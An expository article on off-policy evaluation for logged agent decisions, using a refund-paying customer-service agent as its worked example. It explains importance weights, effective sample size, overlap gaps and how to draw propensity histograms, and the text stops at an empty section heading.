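# Propensity Histograms and Overlap Plots for Logged Agent Decisions

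## Logged decisions, propensities and overlap

Off-policy evaluation estimates how one decision rule would perform from records of decisions that a different rule made. Researchers use it for medical treatments, advertising, search engines and, more recently, software agents built on language models. It works only where the old rule sometimes did what the new rule would do. Researchers can check this with propensity histograms and overlap plots, which show how probable the logged actions were, how many of those probabilities are extreme, and which situations have enough relevant cases in the log.

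A company might run a customer-service agent that answers messages, looks up orders, pays refunds and passes difficult cases to staff, with every step logged. If the company develops a revised agent that is more generous with refunds, it will want to know how often that agent would do harm, such as by paying a fraudster, before any customer uses it. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AGENT-RISK* that such a company starts from its logs because they already exist, while a live trial would expose users to the harm it is trying to measure. In *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2014) made a similar case for search engines, where a controlled experiment can take weeks and expose real users to failures.

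The *state* is everything the agent's choice may depend on at one decision, such as the conversation so far and the customer's order history. The *action* is what the agent does next. A *policy* is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The *behavior policy* produced the logged actions, and the *target policy* is a different policy whose results the company wants to estimate. The *propensity* of an action in a state is its probability under the behavior policy. In this example, the *outcome* is 1 if harm followed and 0 if it did not.

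### The inverse-propensity estimate

For each logged decision, divide the target policy's probability of the logged action by the action's propensity. The result is the *importance ratio*, also called the weight. A ratio of 4 means that the target policy would take this action in this state four times as often as the behavior policy did, so the record has to stand in for four. The inverse-propensity estimate of the target policy's average outcome is

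(1/n) × Σ (ratio × outcome),

where the sum runs over the n records. *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces* (2023) credits the method to Horvitz and Thompson, two statisticians who published it in 1952.

Suppose 1,000 customers ask for a refund without a receipt and, for simplicity, that all these requests are the same state. The behavior policy pays with probability 0.1 and passes the case to staff with probability 0.9. The log holds 100 payments, 20 of them harmful, and 900 handovers, 9 of them harmful, so the logged harm rate is 2.9%. The revised agent would pay with probability 0.4 and hand over with probability 0.6. Each payment gets a ratio of 4 and each handover a ratio of 2/3, so the estimated harm rate is (4 × 20 + 2/3 × 9) / 1,000, or 8.6%. Calculating the rate directly from 40% payments at a harm rate of 20% and 60% handovers at 1% gives the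 same result.

The estimate is unbiased (its average over many hypothetical logs equals the true value) under two conditions. The recorded propensities must be right, and there must be *overlap*: every action the target policy may take in a state also has positive behavior-policy probability there. Write b(a|s) and t(a|s) for the behavior and target policies' probabilities of action a in state s, and h(s,a) for the expected outcome of that action in that state. Over the behavior policy's random choices in state s, ratio times outcome has the average

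Σₐ b(a|s) × [t(a|s) / b(a|s)] × h(s,a)

= Σₐ t(a|s) × h(s,a)

= the target policy's expected outcome in state s.

Averaging over the states then gives the target policy's overall value, provided both policies face the same mix of states.

The result depends on the cancellation in the first line. The b in front of the bracket is the probability with which the agent really acted, and the b inside it is the logged probability. If the log has 0.05 for the payments where the true probability was 0.1, their ratio doubles to 8 and the estimate rises from 8.6% to about 16.6%. Li and colleagues warn that such errors matter most near zero, because the estimate uses the reciprocal of the logged propensity. An error of 0.01 hardly changes the ratio at a propensity of 0.5, but it doubles the ratio when 0.02 is logged as 0.01.

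A failure of overlap is harder to notice. Suppose the old agent never paid in this state. The log then holds 1,000 handovers, each with a ratio of 0.6, and at a harm rate of 1%, ten of them are harmful. The estimate is 0.6%, while the true rate is still 8.6%. The estimate is too low because the log contains none of the payments that would cause nearly all the harm. The calculation still runs without a division by zero, because an action with a true propensity of zero never gets into the log.

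*Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) uses a slightly weaker condition. It requires a positive propensity only for actions whose outcome is not zero, because a missing record with an outcome of zero would have added nothing to the sum. The weaker condition is of limited help, since the company would have to know beforehand which of the actions it never logged have an outcome of zero.

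Most agents make many decisions before an episode ends. A *trajectory* is one complete sequence of states and actions, such as one agent episode, and its ratio is the product of the ratios at its steps. The probabilities of the customer's replies are the same under either policy, so they cancel. Ten steps with a ratio of 1.5 each multiply to about 58, so a revision that looks mild at every step can produce a few very large weights. For this or similar reasons, some evaluations consider only single decisions. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates a deployed language-model coach turn by turn and expressly does not claim an unbiased estimate of the value of whole conversations.

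### Effective sample size

Unequal weights waste data. The *effective sample size* is the usual one-number summary of how much:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted records that the log is equivalent to. For four records with weights 1, 1, 1 and 1, the formula gives 16/4 = 4. With weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 3.4, the sum is still 4, but the squares add up to 11.68 and the effective sample size falls to about 1.4, because one record has 85% of the weight. With weights 0, 0, 0 and 4, one record has all the weight and the effective sample size is exactly 1.

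*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces the usual formula for effective sample size to a 1992 technical report by Kong. The formula approximates the number of records drawn directly from the target policy that would give an estimate with the same variance. Computing that number exactly is usually impossible, but Elvira, Martino and Robert argue that the formula rests on too many unrealistic assumptions to be even a reasonable approximation. Its value always lies between 1 and n, so it cannot show that an estimate has infinite variance. It also ignores the outcome, even though the same weights may work well for estimating the average length of a conversation and badly for estimating a rare harm.

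A high effective sample size is evidence that the weights in the log are even, but it gives no information about actions absent from the log. In the refund example, the effective sample size is 500 out of 1,000 when the old agent paid 10% of the time. When it never paid, all the weights equal 0.6 and the effective sample size is 1,000, even though the estimate misses almost all the harm. The only sign of this problem in the weights is their average, which is 0.6 instead of the roughly 1 expected with overlap.

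### Structural and practical gaps

An action can be absent from a log for two reasons. A *structural gap* is a state-action pair that the behavior policy could never produce, however long the log. A *practical gap* is a pair that the policy could produce but that is absent or very rare in this log. *Feasible Dose–Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (Bao and Schomaker, 2025) uses an example that comes close to both, the concentration of an HIV drug in children's blood. Children who clear the drug slowly may be unable to reach very low concentrations at any acceptable dose, while children who clear it fast could reach very high concentrations but rarely do at standard doses.

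For the customer-service agent, a hard-coded block on refunds above some amount creates a structural gap. Zhao and colleagues describe another. They logged 7,200 episodes of an agent working in a sandbox, under a safety gate that let every command through, and asked what would happen under two stricter gates that refuse risky commands and let the agent try again. They could not answer this from the log for either gate, because the old gate never refused anything, so no log collected under it contains an agent's reaction to a refusal.

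Epidemiologists call overlap "positivity", and Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, call structural failures "deterministic" and practical failures "stochastic". They give a small table of patients in which one group has 15 treated people and no untreated ones. They imagine two populations that could produce this table, one where people of this kind cannot go untreated and another where they go untreated with probability 0.01 but the sample happened to contain none. They call the second sample "unlucky", which seems the wrong word, because at 1% a group of 15 has no untreated member about 86% of the time. A group would need 299 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one. The empty cell looks the same in both populations, so telling them apart requires background knowledge or assumptions. An agent's operator can often do this more easily than an epidemiologist, by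 reading the code to see whether a rule forbids the action.

The border is not perfectly sharp. Doctors occasionally give penicillin to patients who are allergic to it, so the probability is above zero, but Zivich and colleagues still count this as a structural violation. Their formal condition requires a probability above a small positive floor. An agent's action with a one-in-a-billion probability should be treated the same way.

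Practical and structural gaps have different remedies. A longer log will in principle fill a practical gap, and a statistical model can bridge one using data from similar states, but this assumes that the model is right. Neither removes a structural gap, so the company has to change what it evaluates or reports. It can leave out the affected states, evaluate a revised agent that behaves like the old one in them, or report a range of possible harm rates instead of a single figure.

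### Recorded and estimated propensities

A propensity is *recorded* if the system logs it when it draws the action, and *estimated* if an analyst fits it afterwards. Li and colleagues recorded theirs, but some logs contain no propensities. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) uses logs from an online advertising company in which nobody had recorded any randomization, and perhaps none had taken place. Language-model agents present the same problem. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), the logged behavior may come from a mixture of several model configurations. The paper treats the behavior policy as unknown and avoids ratios entirely by training a model to simulate what the target policy would do.

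Simple counting cannot estimate an agent's propensities. If the state is a whole conversation, almost no state occurs twice, so the observed frequency is 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for every other action. The analyst therefore needs a model that pools similar states, and the estimated propensities then depend partly on the model's settings. Zivich and colleagues demonstrate this on their table of patients with a random forest, a flexible method that averages many decision trees. When they required at least ten people in each final branch, the estimates were close to those from ordinary logistic regression. With a minimum of five, the forest could return a probability of exactly zero for the sparse group. An estimated propensity of zero may therefore reflect either the agent's behavior or the model's settings.

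The health-coaching evaluation estimated propensities by multiplying the probabilities from two classifiers, one for the coach's choice of tool and one for its choice of style. This assumes that the two choices are independent given the recorded features. The calibration error, an average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.050 for style and 0.157 for tool. An estimated propensity of 0.05 is hard to trust when the average gap is 0.157.

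Overlap does not rule out confounding, in which hidden causes affect both the action and the outcome. For example, if staff overrode the agent after hearing something suspicious on the telephone, and the log holds only text, an overlap plot cannot distinguish those cases from the rest. Taufiq (2024) stresses in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* that under confounding, even infinite data may leave the effect of an action undetermined.

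### From two treatments to two policies

The propensity score comes from medical and social statistics. In *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983) defined it for a choice between two treatments, as the probability that a person receives treatment 1 given what investigators measured about that person beforehand. They proved that among people with the same score, the treated and the untreated have the same distribution of those measured characteristics, so a comparison can use a single number in place of a long list of characteristics. Investigators know the score in a randomized trial but have to estimate it elsewhere. Rosenbaum and Rubin's condition for a valid comparison, "strongly ignorable" treatment assignment, requires both no hidden confounding and a score strictly between 0 and 1 for everyone.

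That second requirement suits a study that compares treating everybody with treating nobody, but evaluating a policy can require less. *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* sets out the general condition, which is only that whatever can happen under the new rule must also be possible in the data. For example, a revised agent that never pays refunds to unverified accounts can be evaluated without any logged refunds to them. The condition applies to any number of actions. Reinforcement-learning researchers call it "coverage", as *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) notes when it extends its method from treated and untreated patients to a target policy and the policy that produced the data.

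An overlap plot for an agent compares two policies on the same logged states, whereas the classical plot compares treated with untreated people, and both groups have to be present wherever the investigator wants a conclusion. Where the target policy would take actions that the behavior policy avoided, the company has no evidence about the agent it is considering deploying. Actions that the behavior policy often takes but the target policy would avoid are a smaller problem, because they only leave the company with some records it cannot use.

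## How the displays are drawn, with a worked example

Suppose the customer-service agent has handled 10,000 refund requests. Each request is one decision, either to pay the refund or to escalate the case to staff, and the system recorded the exact propensities. There are three types of request, and a revised agent would pay more often for each type.

| State type | States | Behavior policy's refund probability | Target policy's refund probability | Weight of a logged refund | Weight of a logged escalation |
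|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Disputed | 900 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.53 |
| Large amount | 100 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 900 | 0.10 |

Overlap holds because the behavior policy could have paid a refund in every state. But at a probability of 0.001, 100 large-amount requests produce 0.1 refunds on average, and the chance that the log contains none is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. So the log has a practical gap for large-amount requests, though it is well supported elsewhere. How the analyst draws the displays determines whether they reveal this gap.

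### The mirrored histogram

A mirrored histogram has one set of bars above a horizontal axis and another set below it. The age pyramid, with men on one side and women on the other, is a familiar example. *Visualizing distributions*, a textbook chapter on data graphics, notes that this layout works for exactly two distributions. In halfmoon, a package for the statistical language R, *geom mirrored histogram* counts the records in each bin, makes one group's counts negative, and stops with an error if it finds a third group.

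In medical and social research, the axis shows the propensity of treatment, with treated people plotted above it and untreated people below. *Visual Diagnostic Tools for Causal Inference*, a post on the statistics blog Live Free or Dichotomize, recommends checking such a plot for three problems: groups that do not overlap, people with no chance of one of the treatments, and extreme weights. In a simulated example of poor overlap, some propensities are very close to 1 and one untreated person has a weight above 500. The example weights untreated people by 1/(1 − propensity), so this person had more than a 99.8% chance of treatment.

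For an agent, the two sides should be the two policies. The analyst goes through the logged states one by one:

1. Find the behavior policy's refund probability in the state. This is the state's position on the axis.
2. Add that same probability to the upward bar at this position. The finished bar is the number of refunds to expect in the log.
3. Ask the target policy for its refund probability in the same state, without carrying out any action, and add it to the downward bar.

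| Position on the axis | Upward: expected logged refunds | Downward: expected target refunds | Downward ÷ upward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,500 | 5,400 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 45 | 450 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 90 | 900 |

The last column repeats the weights of a logged refund. When the states in a bin differ, the column gives the expected average weight of the refunds logged in that bin. A long downward bar under a short upward one means the target policy would often issue refunds where the log has few refunds to learn from. These steps don't depend on which action the agent drew, so the large-amount requests appear in the plot even when the log contains no refund for any of them.

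Escalations need a separate plot. At propensities of 0.5, 0.95 and 0.999, the upward bars show 4,500, 855 and 99.9 expected escalations, and the downward bars show 3,600, 450 and 10. Each upward bar is longer than the downward bar at the same propensity, so the log has plenty of escalations.

The classical plot, with logged refunds above and logged escalations below, would also look lopsided at 0.001. But because it leaves out the target policy, it would look the same if the revised agent paid large amounts with a probability of 0.001, like the old one, and then there would be no problem.

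A weighted version of the display is a useful second check. *Evaluating your propensity score model*, a chapter of the online textbook *Causal Inference in R*, draws the propensity distributions before and after weighting. For the agent, the analyst weights each logged refund by its importance ratio, and the upward bars should then roughly match the downward ones. They do match at propensities of 0.5 and 0.05, where the bars are about 5,400 and 450. At 0.001 the downward bar is 90, but the weighted upward bar can't come close to that in a log of this size, because each large refund counts as 900 and the bar can only be 0, 900, 1,800 and so on.

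### Plotting only the logged actions

The log already has one propensity per record, that of the action the agent took, so a quicker option is to draw a histogram of this column. On average, the histogram would have 9,000 records at 0.5, 855 at 0.95, 99.9 at 0.999, 45 at 0.05 and 0.1 at 0.001.

Plotting the propensities of logged actions is a bad way to look for gaps. In nine logs out of ten, all 100 large-amount requests have a logged propensity of 0.999 because the agent escalated every one of them, so the states with the worst support for the new policy look like the best-supported states in the log. An action with a propensity of 0.001 is logged once in a thousand chances, so rare actions, which are the concern, appear in the plot only in proportion to their propensity. If every state in a log had a refund propensity of 0.01, about 99% of the logged propensities would still be 0.99.

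Weights have the same defect, because they are computed only for logged actions. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) avoids it by defining overlap through a bound W. In every state the behavior policy can reach, the target policy's probability of any action must be at most W times the behavior policy's. For the refund log, W is 900 regardless of which actions the agent sampled, while the largest weight in most such logs is 10. The paper also warns that PPO, a common training method that limits how far a new policy moves from the old one, does not guarantee the bound for unsampled actions, because its limit applies only to sampled ones.

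*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, described earlier, reports a statistic of this type. At most 0.29% of its weights hit a cap of 50, which it cites as a sign that weights rarely become very large. That may well be true for the logged turns. But nine times out of ten, no weight in the refund log would exceed 50, and the revised agent would still pay 90 large refunds with no precedent in the log.

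### Counting extreme propensities

An extreme-propensity count summarizes overlap as a number instead of a plot. The function positivity_check in ehrapy, a software package for analyzing health records, estimates each patient's propensity, then returns the share of patients with propensities between 0.05 and 0.95 and the number outside that range. In the example in its documentation, 98.1% of patients are inside the range and 34 are outside.

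The same rule, applied to the refund propensities in the example, puts 9,900 states inside the interval and 100 outside. The 900 disputed states count as inside because their propensity is exactly 0.05 and the interval includes its endpoints. A cutoff of 0.051 would move them all outside, raising that count to 1,000. A rounding error that stored 0.05 as 0.0499999 would have the same effect.

The choice of what to count matters even more than the cutoff:

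| What the analyst counts | Below 0.01 | Below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| States whose refund propensity is below the cutoff | 100 | 1,000 |
| Logged actions whose own propensity is below the cutoff (expected) | 0.1 | 45.1 |
| Target policy's actions whose propensity is below the cutoff (expected) | 90 | 540 |

The company wants the bottom row, which shows that 5.4% of what the revised agent would do has a propensity below 0.1, and 0.9% has one below 0.01. The top row would be just as high even if the revised agent never paid in these states. The middle row is the easiest to calculate because it comes straight from the propensity column of the log, but it is 12 times too small at the 0.1 cutoff and 900 times too small at 0.01.

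A count of extreme weights also doesn't measure how extreme they are. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) evaluates several treatment policies on 500 patient trajectories and counts the weights above 10, after scaling the weights to average 1. For a policy that treats at random, only 0.2% of weights are above 10. This is one patient of the 500, but that patient's weight is 494.2, about 99% of the total, so the effective sample size is 1.0. An unmodified language model has five times as many weights above 10, yet its effective sample size is slightly better, at 2.1.

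### Mean weight and effective sample size in the same log

*Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends checking that the mean weight is close to 1, the effective sample size is close to the number of records, and the confidence interval is narrow. All three checks agree in the paper's example, but in the refund log the first two agree and are still wrong.

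A log without a large-amount refund, with the other counts at their expected values, has 4,500 weights of 1.2, 4,500 of 0.8, 45 of 10, 855 of about 0.53 and 100 of about 0.10. The weights add up to 9,910 and their squares to about 14,100. The mean weight is therefore 0.99 and the effective sample size is 9,910² / 14,100, or about 6,970, and both look acceptable.

If the agent does pay one of the large amounts, the sum of the weights rises to about 10,810, but the new record adds 900² = 810,000 to the sum of their squares, so the effective sample size falls to about 142. The second log looks far worse than the first, even though it has more evidence because it includes one case of the action that was missing.

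The estimate changes just as abruptly. Suppose half of the 90 large refunds that the revised agent would pay go to fraudsters, so the true number of harmful refunds is 45. A log with no large refund gives an estimate of 0. A log with one gives 900 if that customer was a fraudster and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased, so it averages 45 over many logs, but no single log gives an estimate near 45.

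In simulation, too, diagnostics can look good when the estimate is poor. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes how a sampler can draw many records with moderate ratios and a reassuring variance while the estimate is far too low. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) argues that a small estimated variance is necessary for an accurate estimate but not sufficient. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) similarly says that a low effective sample size is a symptom of trouble, but a high one does not imply that the method is working. But in one example by Elvira and colleagues, the usual formula gives a low effective sample size although the weighted sample estimates the quantity of interest better than direct sampling would.

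When the behavior policy's probabilities for all actions are on record, the analyst can take the luck of the draw out of the calculation. As Elvira and colleagues show in their derivation, for weights that average 1 the usual formula stands in for n / E[W²], where E[W²] is the expected squared weight. In one state this is

Σₐ t(a|s)² / b(a|s),

with t and b again the target and behavior policies' probabilities. It comes to 1.04 in a routine state, 5.26 in a disputed one and 810.01 in a large-amount one. The average over the log is 0.9 × 1.04 + 0.09 × 5.26 + 0.01 × 810.01, or about 9.51, and 10,000 / 9.51 is about 1,050. Hardly any actual log has an effective sample size near 1,050, since the usual values are about 6,970 and 142. But 1,050 is the same for every log with these states, and the parts of the sum show where the problem lies: 1% of the states contribute 85% of the expected squared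 weight.

A low effective sample size is also easy to overinterpret, because a single large weight can cause it even when most of the records are relevant to the target policy. In the log with one large refund, the effective sample size is 142, or 1.4% of the 10,000 records. Leaving out the 100 large-amount states raises it to about 6,950, although the other 9,900 records were just as relevant before. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore seems wrong to claim that an effective sample size of 500 from 10,000 records means that 95% of the data is irrelevant to the target policy.

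A fixed cutoff does not solve the problem either. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested a warning rule on simulated logs with known propensities. The rule flagged a setting if the effective sample size was below 36% of the records or if a separate measure of missing support was above 0.02. It was useful on simulations not used to choose the cutoffs, where the inverse-propensity estimate was off by more than 10% in 52% of the flagged settings and 7% of the others. But the cutoffs did not carry over to another set with far more records per log, where no estimate was off by 10%. The usual refund log has an effective sample size of 70% of its records, well above the 36% cutoff.

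Li also tested whether a company with only one log could use the effective sample size to decide which of several candidate policies to trust. Across 450 logs with 12 candidates each, the median correlation between effective sample size and error was only −0.11, and the correlation was negative, as expected, in 58% of the logs. Logging systems were much easier to rank than candidate policies.

### The support map

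Gaps are easier to deal with once the company knows where they are. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) argues that inspecting weights and propensities in aggregate, or one record at a time, does not show in which situations overlap fails. A support map does this by state. In its simplest form it is a table with one row per type of state, here for the usual log with no large-amount refund:

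| State type | Expected logged refunds | Chance of no logged refund | Mean weight | Effective sample size | Support for the target's refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 4,500 | Practically zero | 1.00 | 8,654 of 9,000 | Good |
| Disputed | 45 | Practically zero | 1.00 | 171 of 900 | Thin |
| Large amount | 0.1 | 90% | 0.10 | 100 of 100 | **Flag: none** |

The large-amount states have the highest possible effective sample size because all 100 weights are equal, as they were for the agent that never paid in the earlier example. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) warns against treating a high effective sample size as proof of coverage. The gap in coverage again shows in the mean weight, which is 0.10 within the large-amount group when it should be about 1. The mean over the whole log is 0.99 because so few states are in this group.

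The effective sample sizes of separate groups do not add up to the overall figure. Causal Inference in R gives an example with 354 days at a theme park, 60 of which had extra morning opening hours. The effective sample size is about 47 for those 60 days and 291 for the other 294, but only 160 for all the days together, because the typical weights of the two groups also differ.

The line between thin and missing support is a matter of judgment. With 45 disputed refunds and a harm rate of 20%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 6 percentage points, which is rough but usable. To expect 45 large-amount refunds, the company would need a log 450 times as long, or 4.5 million requests, so it would do better to treat this gap as if it were structural.

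The map can hide a problem if a row combines states that should be separate. If the company put disputed and large-amount requests in one row, the row would have 1,000 states, with 45.1 expected logged refunds against 540 under the target policy. The quotient is 12, not much worse than for the disputed states alone, so the row would not be flagged. Someone has to know that the amount matters, or an algorithm has to learn the groups from the data. When numbers rather than categories describe the states, the map can be drawn as an image. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes a version in which regions that the behavior policy visits often are bright and those that only the target policy would visit are dark. If there are large dark gaps where rewards are at stake, the paper advises expecting overly cautious results or not attempting an improvement at all.

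Structural gaps need their own mark on the map, because a longer log would not fill them. The company can only mark them if it knows which actions its rules blocked. Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot*, describe a Microsoft support agent that must follow fixed business rules, such as transferring customers who ask for a human. In each state, they logged both the full list of candidate actions and those the rules allowed. They can use the log to estimate the effect of a planned rule change that removes actions. If the change adds actions, they cannot formally estimate its effect, but they can find the states where the new actions would become available and have people judge the risk.

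### Identical histograms for different policies

An analyst might instead draw the distribution of the behavior policy's refund probabilities upward and that of the target policy's downward. The two halves can match even when the policies are not similar.

Suppose the behavior policy pays with probability 0.9 in half of the states and 0.1 in the rest, and the target policy does the reverse. Each policy has half its states at 0.9 and half at 0.1, so the histograms are mirror images and both policies pay half the time overall, even though their probabilities differ in every state. Nine in ten records have a weight of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and the tenth has a weight of 0.9/0.1, or 9. The expected squared weight is 0.1²/0.9 + 0.9²/0.1, or about 8.11, so the effective sample size is about 12% of the log.

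Plotting both sides against the behavior policy's probability does reveal the swap. With 10,000 states, the plot shows 4,500 refunds above the axis and 500 below it at 0.9, and 500 above and 4,500 below at 0.1.

An overlap plot with a shared propensity axis can still miss disagreement among states at the same position on that axis. If the behavior policy pays with probability 0.5 in every state, while the target policy pays with probability 0.9 in half the states and 0.1 in the others, the plot shows a single pair of equal bars. The effect of this hidden disagreement is limited because no weight at propensity p can exceed 1/p. At 0.5, the largest possible weight is 2, and the expected effective sample size cannot fall below half the number of logged decisions. This limit does not apply when the two policies have separate axes.

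### Axes and bins

On a linear vertical axis, the most important bar in the refund plot is nearly invisible. If the bar for 5,400 refunds is 10 centimeters long, the bar for 90 is less than 2 millimeters long, and the bar for 0.1 is too short to print. A logarithmic axis makes all three visible, but it has no zero for the bars to start from, so their lengths are no longer proportional to the counts. Printing the counts next to the bars is a better solution.

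A logarithmic horizontal axis is more helpful because it clearly separates 0.001 from 0.05. It also squeezes together the propensities near 1, but this does little harm, since an action with a propensity of 0.95 can have a weight of at most about 1.05. A logarithmic axis cannot show a propensity of exactly zero, so structural gaps need a separate column at the left edge.

Effective sample sizes often need a logarithmic axis. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) studies a procedure in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt and a scoring program picks the best. On a set of 3,973 school mathematics problems, the effective sample size equals the size of the set when the model writes one answer per problem, but falls to about 25 with 256 answers and about 10 with 512. On a linear axis, the last two would both look like zero. A second panel plots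 the share of prompts with nonzero weight, which is 0.5% at N = 512.

Bin width can also hide a gap. Thirty equal bins between 0 and 1 separate the large-amount states from the disputed ones, while ten bins combine them. *Visualizing distributions* advises always trying several widths. With bins 0.05 wide, the disputed states lie exactly on the edge between the first two bins, and where they go depends on the program's default, which few people check. *Visualize Continuous Variables*, a teaching page on histograms, notes that this default varies between programs. If the program puts the disputed states in the lower bin, they join the large-amount states, and the ratio of the two bars is again 12 instead of separate ratios of 10 and 900.

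Smooth density curves avoid bins but cause a worse problem here, because they tend to show data where there are none, especially in the tails. *Visualizing distributions* gives an example in which a curve of passengers' ages extends below zero. A smooth curve of the refund log could likewise fill the gap between 0.001 and 0.05, which an overlap plot should leave empty.

### More than two actions

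Each side of the histogram shows one policy, so the method also works for an agent with twenty actions, but it then needs twenty plots, one per action. Alternatively, one plot can pool all the actions, with each state contributing an entry for each action. For the refund log, the pooled upward bars at 0.001, 0.05, 0.5, 0.95 and 0.999 are 0.1, 45, 9,000, 855 and 99.9, and the downward bars are 90, 450, 9,000, 450 and 10. The gap at 0.001 remains, but the bars at 0.5 now match exactly, even though the policies differ in those states, because the extra refunds and the missing escalations cancel out.

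Some actions have several parts, like the health coach's choices of tool and style. Separate plots for tool and style can both show propensities well above zero even when the combination is rare. If the choices are independent and each has a propensity of 0.2, the pair has a propensity of 0.04, which determines the weight.

A deterministic target policy always takes the same action in a given state, which makes the plot simpler but the weights more uneven. One histogram is enough for any number of actions, and its axis shows the behavior policy's probability of taking the target's chosen action. A record's weight is 1 divided by that probability if the logged action matches the target's choice, and 0 otherwise. If the revised agent paid every refund, the downward bars would be 9,000, 900 and 100. In a log without a large-amount refund, 4,500 records would have a weight of 2, 45 would have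 a weight of 20, and more than half would have a weight of 0. The effective sample size would be about 2,720, compared with 6,970 for the original target policy.

An example from Karampatziakis and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. Their logging policy takes its preferred action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random among 20 actions. They state that for a new policy that agrees with it half the time and otherwise acts randomly, the effective sample size is 1% of the log. This is right if the new policy always takes one arbitrary action in each state where it disagrees, because that action has a propensity of 0.005 and so a weight of 200. If the new policy instead chose at random among all 20 actions half the time in every state, the effective sample size would be about 37% of the log. Both policies depart from the old one about equally often, but only the first, in the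 states where it disagrees, puts all its probability on an action the old one rarely took.

Li varied this kind of disagreement in simulations. His target policies treat a fixed share of people, those with the highest scores, and he simulated logs from three behavior policies, which used the target's own score, a rival model's score and an unrelated score. He set a minimum propensity of 0.02, so no weight could exceed 50. When the behavior policies followed their scores most closely, the median largest weight was 4.0 with the target's own score, 16.2 with the rival's and 50.0 with the unrelated one. The median effective sample sizes, in the same order, were 56%, 42% and 19% of the records. Making the first policy more or less random within the tested range barely changed its overlap. A behavior policy can therefore be quite predictable and still support the evaluation if it tends to make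 the same choices as the target.

Agents that write free text have no fixed list of actions to put on an axis, and almost every reply is unique. *OTROPE* (2026) turns each text into a point in a numerical space where similar texts lie close together. For each text from the target policy, it then divides the distance to the nearest text from the behavior policy by the distance to the nearest other text from the target policy. A ratio near 1 suggests that the log covers this region about as densely as the target policy does. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of chatbot conversations, the typical ratio was below 1. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for scoring programs, it was between 5.7 and 5.9, and the estimation errors were also larger. According to the paper, no finite sample can formally verify overlap. The ratio also depends on how similarity is measured. For example, a reply that grants a refund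 and one that politely refuses it may share most of their words and lie close together.

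## Mathematical results on propensities near zero and one

How much damage a small propensity does to an estimate depends on its exact size and on the target policy.

### How small propensities inflate the variance

Suppose the target policy always takes the same action in a given state, and let p be that action's propensity and r its outcome. A record from this state adds r/p to the inverse-propensity sum with probability p and nothing otherwise, so it adds r on average. The average of the squared contribution is p × (r/p)², or r²/p. The variance per record is therefore

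r²/p − r² = r² × (1/p − 1).

For r = 1, this term is 1 at a propensity of 0.5, 19 at 0.05 and 999 at 0.001. Li and colleagues average it over the states and give the result as the variance of their estimate, but it covers only the variation from the agent's random choices. It leaves out the variation from differences between customers, which would remain even if the company ran the target policy itself.

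If the action causes harm with probability h, the full variance per record is h/p − h². With h at 20%, this gives the third column below:

| Propensity of the target's action | 1/p − 1 | Records for a standard error of 1 percentage point | Records for a 95% chance of at least one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a log of the target policy itself) | 0 | 1,600 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3,600 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 39,600 | 59 |
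| 0.001 | 999 | About 2 million | 2,995 |

The last column follows from (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that an action with propensity p never appears in n visits to the state. For small p this is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, so it takes about 3/p visits to be 95% sure of seeing at least one example. At a propensity of 0.001, a log of 3,000 records probably contains an example, but measuring the harm rate well would take a log hundreds of times longer.

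When the target policy also randomizes, the relevant measure is the expected squared weight, or second moment of the ratio. Each action contributes t²/b, where t and b are its probabilities under the target and behavior policies. An action with b = 0.001 contributes 810 if t is 0.9, but only 0.1 if t is 0.01 and 0.001 if t is 0.001. The contribution stays below 1 as long as t is smaller than the square root of b, here about 0.03. An agent with twenty actions may have many tiny propensities that are harmless because the target policy rarely takes those actions either.

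When a company uses the log to choose among many candidate policies, most methods pick the policy with the best estimate. These methods need a minimum propensity for every action, because a poorly supported policy can get the best estimate by chance. In *Policy learning "without" overlap*, Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022) instead pick the policy with the best lower confidence bound, which penalizes uncertain estimates. They prove that the chosen policy's loss relative to the best candidate depends on the overlap for the best candidate and on how rich the set of candidates is, so the propensities of inferior actions can shrink toward zero at any speed. The proof assumes that propensities are recorded and that outcomes lie between 0 and 1.

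But a tiny t offsets a tiny b only in the absolute error. For rare harms the relative error matters more, and it does not depend on t. If an action has propensity b and harm rate h, the relative standard error of its estimated harm after n visits is about 1/√(nbh), where nbh is the expected number of harmful examples in the log. With 10,000 visits, b = 0.001 and h = 0.5, the log has about five such examples, and the relative error is about 45% whether t is 0.9 or 0.001.

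### Propensities near one

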